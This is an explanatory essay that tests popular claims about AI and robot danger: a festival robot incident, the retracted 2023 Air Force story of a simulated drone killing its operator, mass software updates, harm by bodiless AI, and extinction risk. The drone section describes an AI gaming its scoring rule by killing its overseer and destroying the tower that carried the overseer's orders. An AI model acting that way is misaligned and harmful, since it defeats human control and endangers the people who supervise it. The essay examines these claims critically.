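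How much evidence people need before acting depends partly on how burdensome the precaution is. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn argue in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that decision-makers often have good reason to act before scientists can estimate probabilities. In July 1974, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with modified DNA because they did not know how dangerous these were. After further study, participants at a conference in February 1975 judged the dangers manageable, and the work resumed with safeguards. The pause was a sensible response to an unprecedented danger because the scientists studied the question and were willing to resume the experiments. Hansson's example of a precaution that lasted too long is the lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, which many countries kept after better blood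 tests had made it unnecessary.

### Five claims

The tests rarely show that a claim is simply true or false. More often, one part holds up and another doesn't.

| Claim | What passes | What fails | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A humanoid "attacked" a festival-goer | It moved towards people who were close by | The implied motive; no known cause | A robot moved dangerously near a crowd for unknown reasons |
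| An AI drone "killed its operator" | The idea that a scoring rule could reward this | The event itself; no account of the safeguards | A badly designed drone might do this |
| Someone could turn millions of robots on people with one software update | One update can reach millions of machines | The ability of today's robots to carry out the attack | Shared software could make many robots fail at once |
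| An AI without a body cannot hurt anyone | It has no motors of its own | The word "cannot" | It needs people or equipment, which may refuse or fail |
| AI could cause extinction | Some possible routes; everyone is exposed | No existing system has shown the necessary capability | A serious possibility whose probability nobody knows |

The first claim refers to the festival in Tianjin where a humanoid robot lurched towards spectators behind a barrier. A neutral description wouldn't say the robot "attacked", because the video can't show why it moved, though records from its control system might. Comparing the robot with a human dancer supports some concern, because a dancer who stumbled would usually see the crowd and try to avoid it, and it isn't clear that this robot could do either.

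### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's report of the talk, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, described a simulated test in which an AI drone had to find and destroy missile sites. A human had the final say over each strike. The drone earned points for destroying missiles, so it killed the operator, who sometimes told it not to strike. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

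The story spread quickly, although nobody had died even in the original version. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), one tweet shared hundreds of times said that the AI "started attacking the human operators" and mentioned a simulation only in an attached screenshot.

On 2 June the society added a notice to its website reporting that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. The War Zone pointed out that officials at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at a single base, so their denial alone would not have settled the matter. Hamilton's retraction is stronger evidence because he was the source of the story.

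Hamilton added that the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He had a point, since trained software does sometimes exploit flaws in its scoring rules. But a drone that could fire on its operator without permission could also have fired on the missiles without permission, so killing the operator would have gained it nothing. His story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless somebody said no. If it needed approval to fire, silencing the operator would leave it unable to score.

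The War Zone asked about other missing safeguards. The designers could have used geofencing, which blocks a machine from acting in certain places, to rule out attacks on their own side. They could also have given the drone a separate kill switch. A thought experiment can't show how often the software would attack its operator, but someone could build the simulation, run it with and without these safeguards, and count the attacks. If the software almost never attacked its operator, even under the careless scoring rule, the estimate of the danger should be lower.

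### One update and millions of robots

RAND's warning that robots may be "one software update or hack away" from attacking people combines a well-supported claim with a speculative one. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. The crash shows that one update can reach millions of machines and cause serious harm before anyone stops it.

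An update that crashes many computers is evidence that an update could shut down many robots, but much weaker evidence that one could make them attack. Many kinds of error can crash a computer, but to carry out an attack, robots would have to find people, reach them and injure them, using bodies that differ from one model to another. A mass shutdown is therefore easier to cause than a mass assault, though it could still hurt people if the robots were carrying patients or driving on a motorway.

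A company can reduce the danger by sending each update to a small share of its robots first. If it began with 1% of a million robots, an obvious fault would affect 10,000 of them before the company could halt the update. Malicious code that waited for a set date would get past this safeguard, because the first robots would seem to work normally.

The symmetry test helps choose between policies. A remote update could also repair a dangerous fault in a million robots overnight, so the mere possibility of a malicious update is not enough to justify banning remote updates. That possibility can still justify making robots check who sent an update, since this would still allow fast repairs.

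### Bodiless AI and extinction

One workable route to harm is enough to refute the claim that an AI without a body cannot hurt anyone. The Aurora generator test demonstrated a route through machinery, and human helpers provide another. A weaker claim, that such an AI would often fail, fits the evidence much better. Anyone who makes this weaker claim should say what would change their mind, such as an AI damaging a real water plant without a person approving its actions.

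The best-known version of the extinction claim is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 leading researchers, executives and public figures signed it, according to *CAIS Statement on AI Existential Risk* (2025). The statement is soberly worded, but it names no steps, safeguards or observation that would lower the estimate. The signatories' expertise is a reason to look into the claim, but it gives readers no reasoning to check.

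RAND's extinction study describes routes to human extinction, such as the mass production of greenhouse gases, and lists the abilities an AI would need to cause it. Nobody has found an AI with all of them. The list and the routes make the claim of extinction risk easier to test, because people can look for those abilities in real systems and for secret chemical plants.

An equally dramatic argument in AI's favor is that it might prevent extinction by helping people stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. Humans have survived natural dangers for about 300,000 years, so by the 3/*T* rule for injury-free hours, these dangers probably cause extinction less than once in 100,000 years, a risk below 0.1% per century. The true figure could be higher, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if humans had died out. Still, an AI that protected people only from nature would probably remove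 a small risk. Any claim that the two arguments balance therefore has to rest mainly on dangers that people create, such as engineered diseases, and nobody knows whether AI will do more to cause those or to prevent them.

The claim alone therefore can't settle whether people should build advanced AI or stop. Extinction would be new and permanent and would affect everyone, so by Hansson's criteria it deserves detailed study even without a reliable probability.

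*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests using two numbers when a single probability would hide how little people know. "Belief" is the probability that the evidence directly supports, and "Plausibility" is 1 minus the probability that the evidence rules it out. If a six-sided die has one side that certainly shows a star, two that certainly don't, and three that nobody has seen, the Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might have good evidence for that number or almost none, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility would show which.
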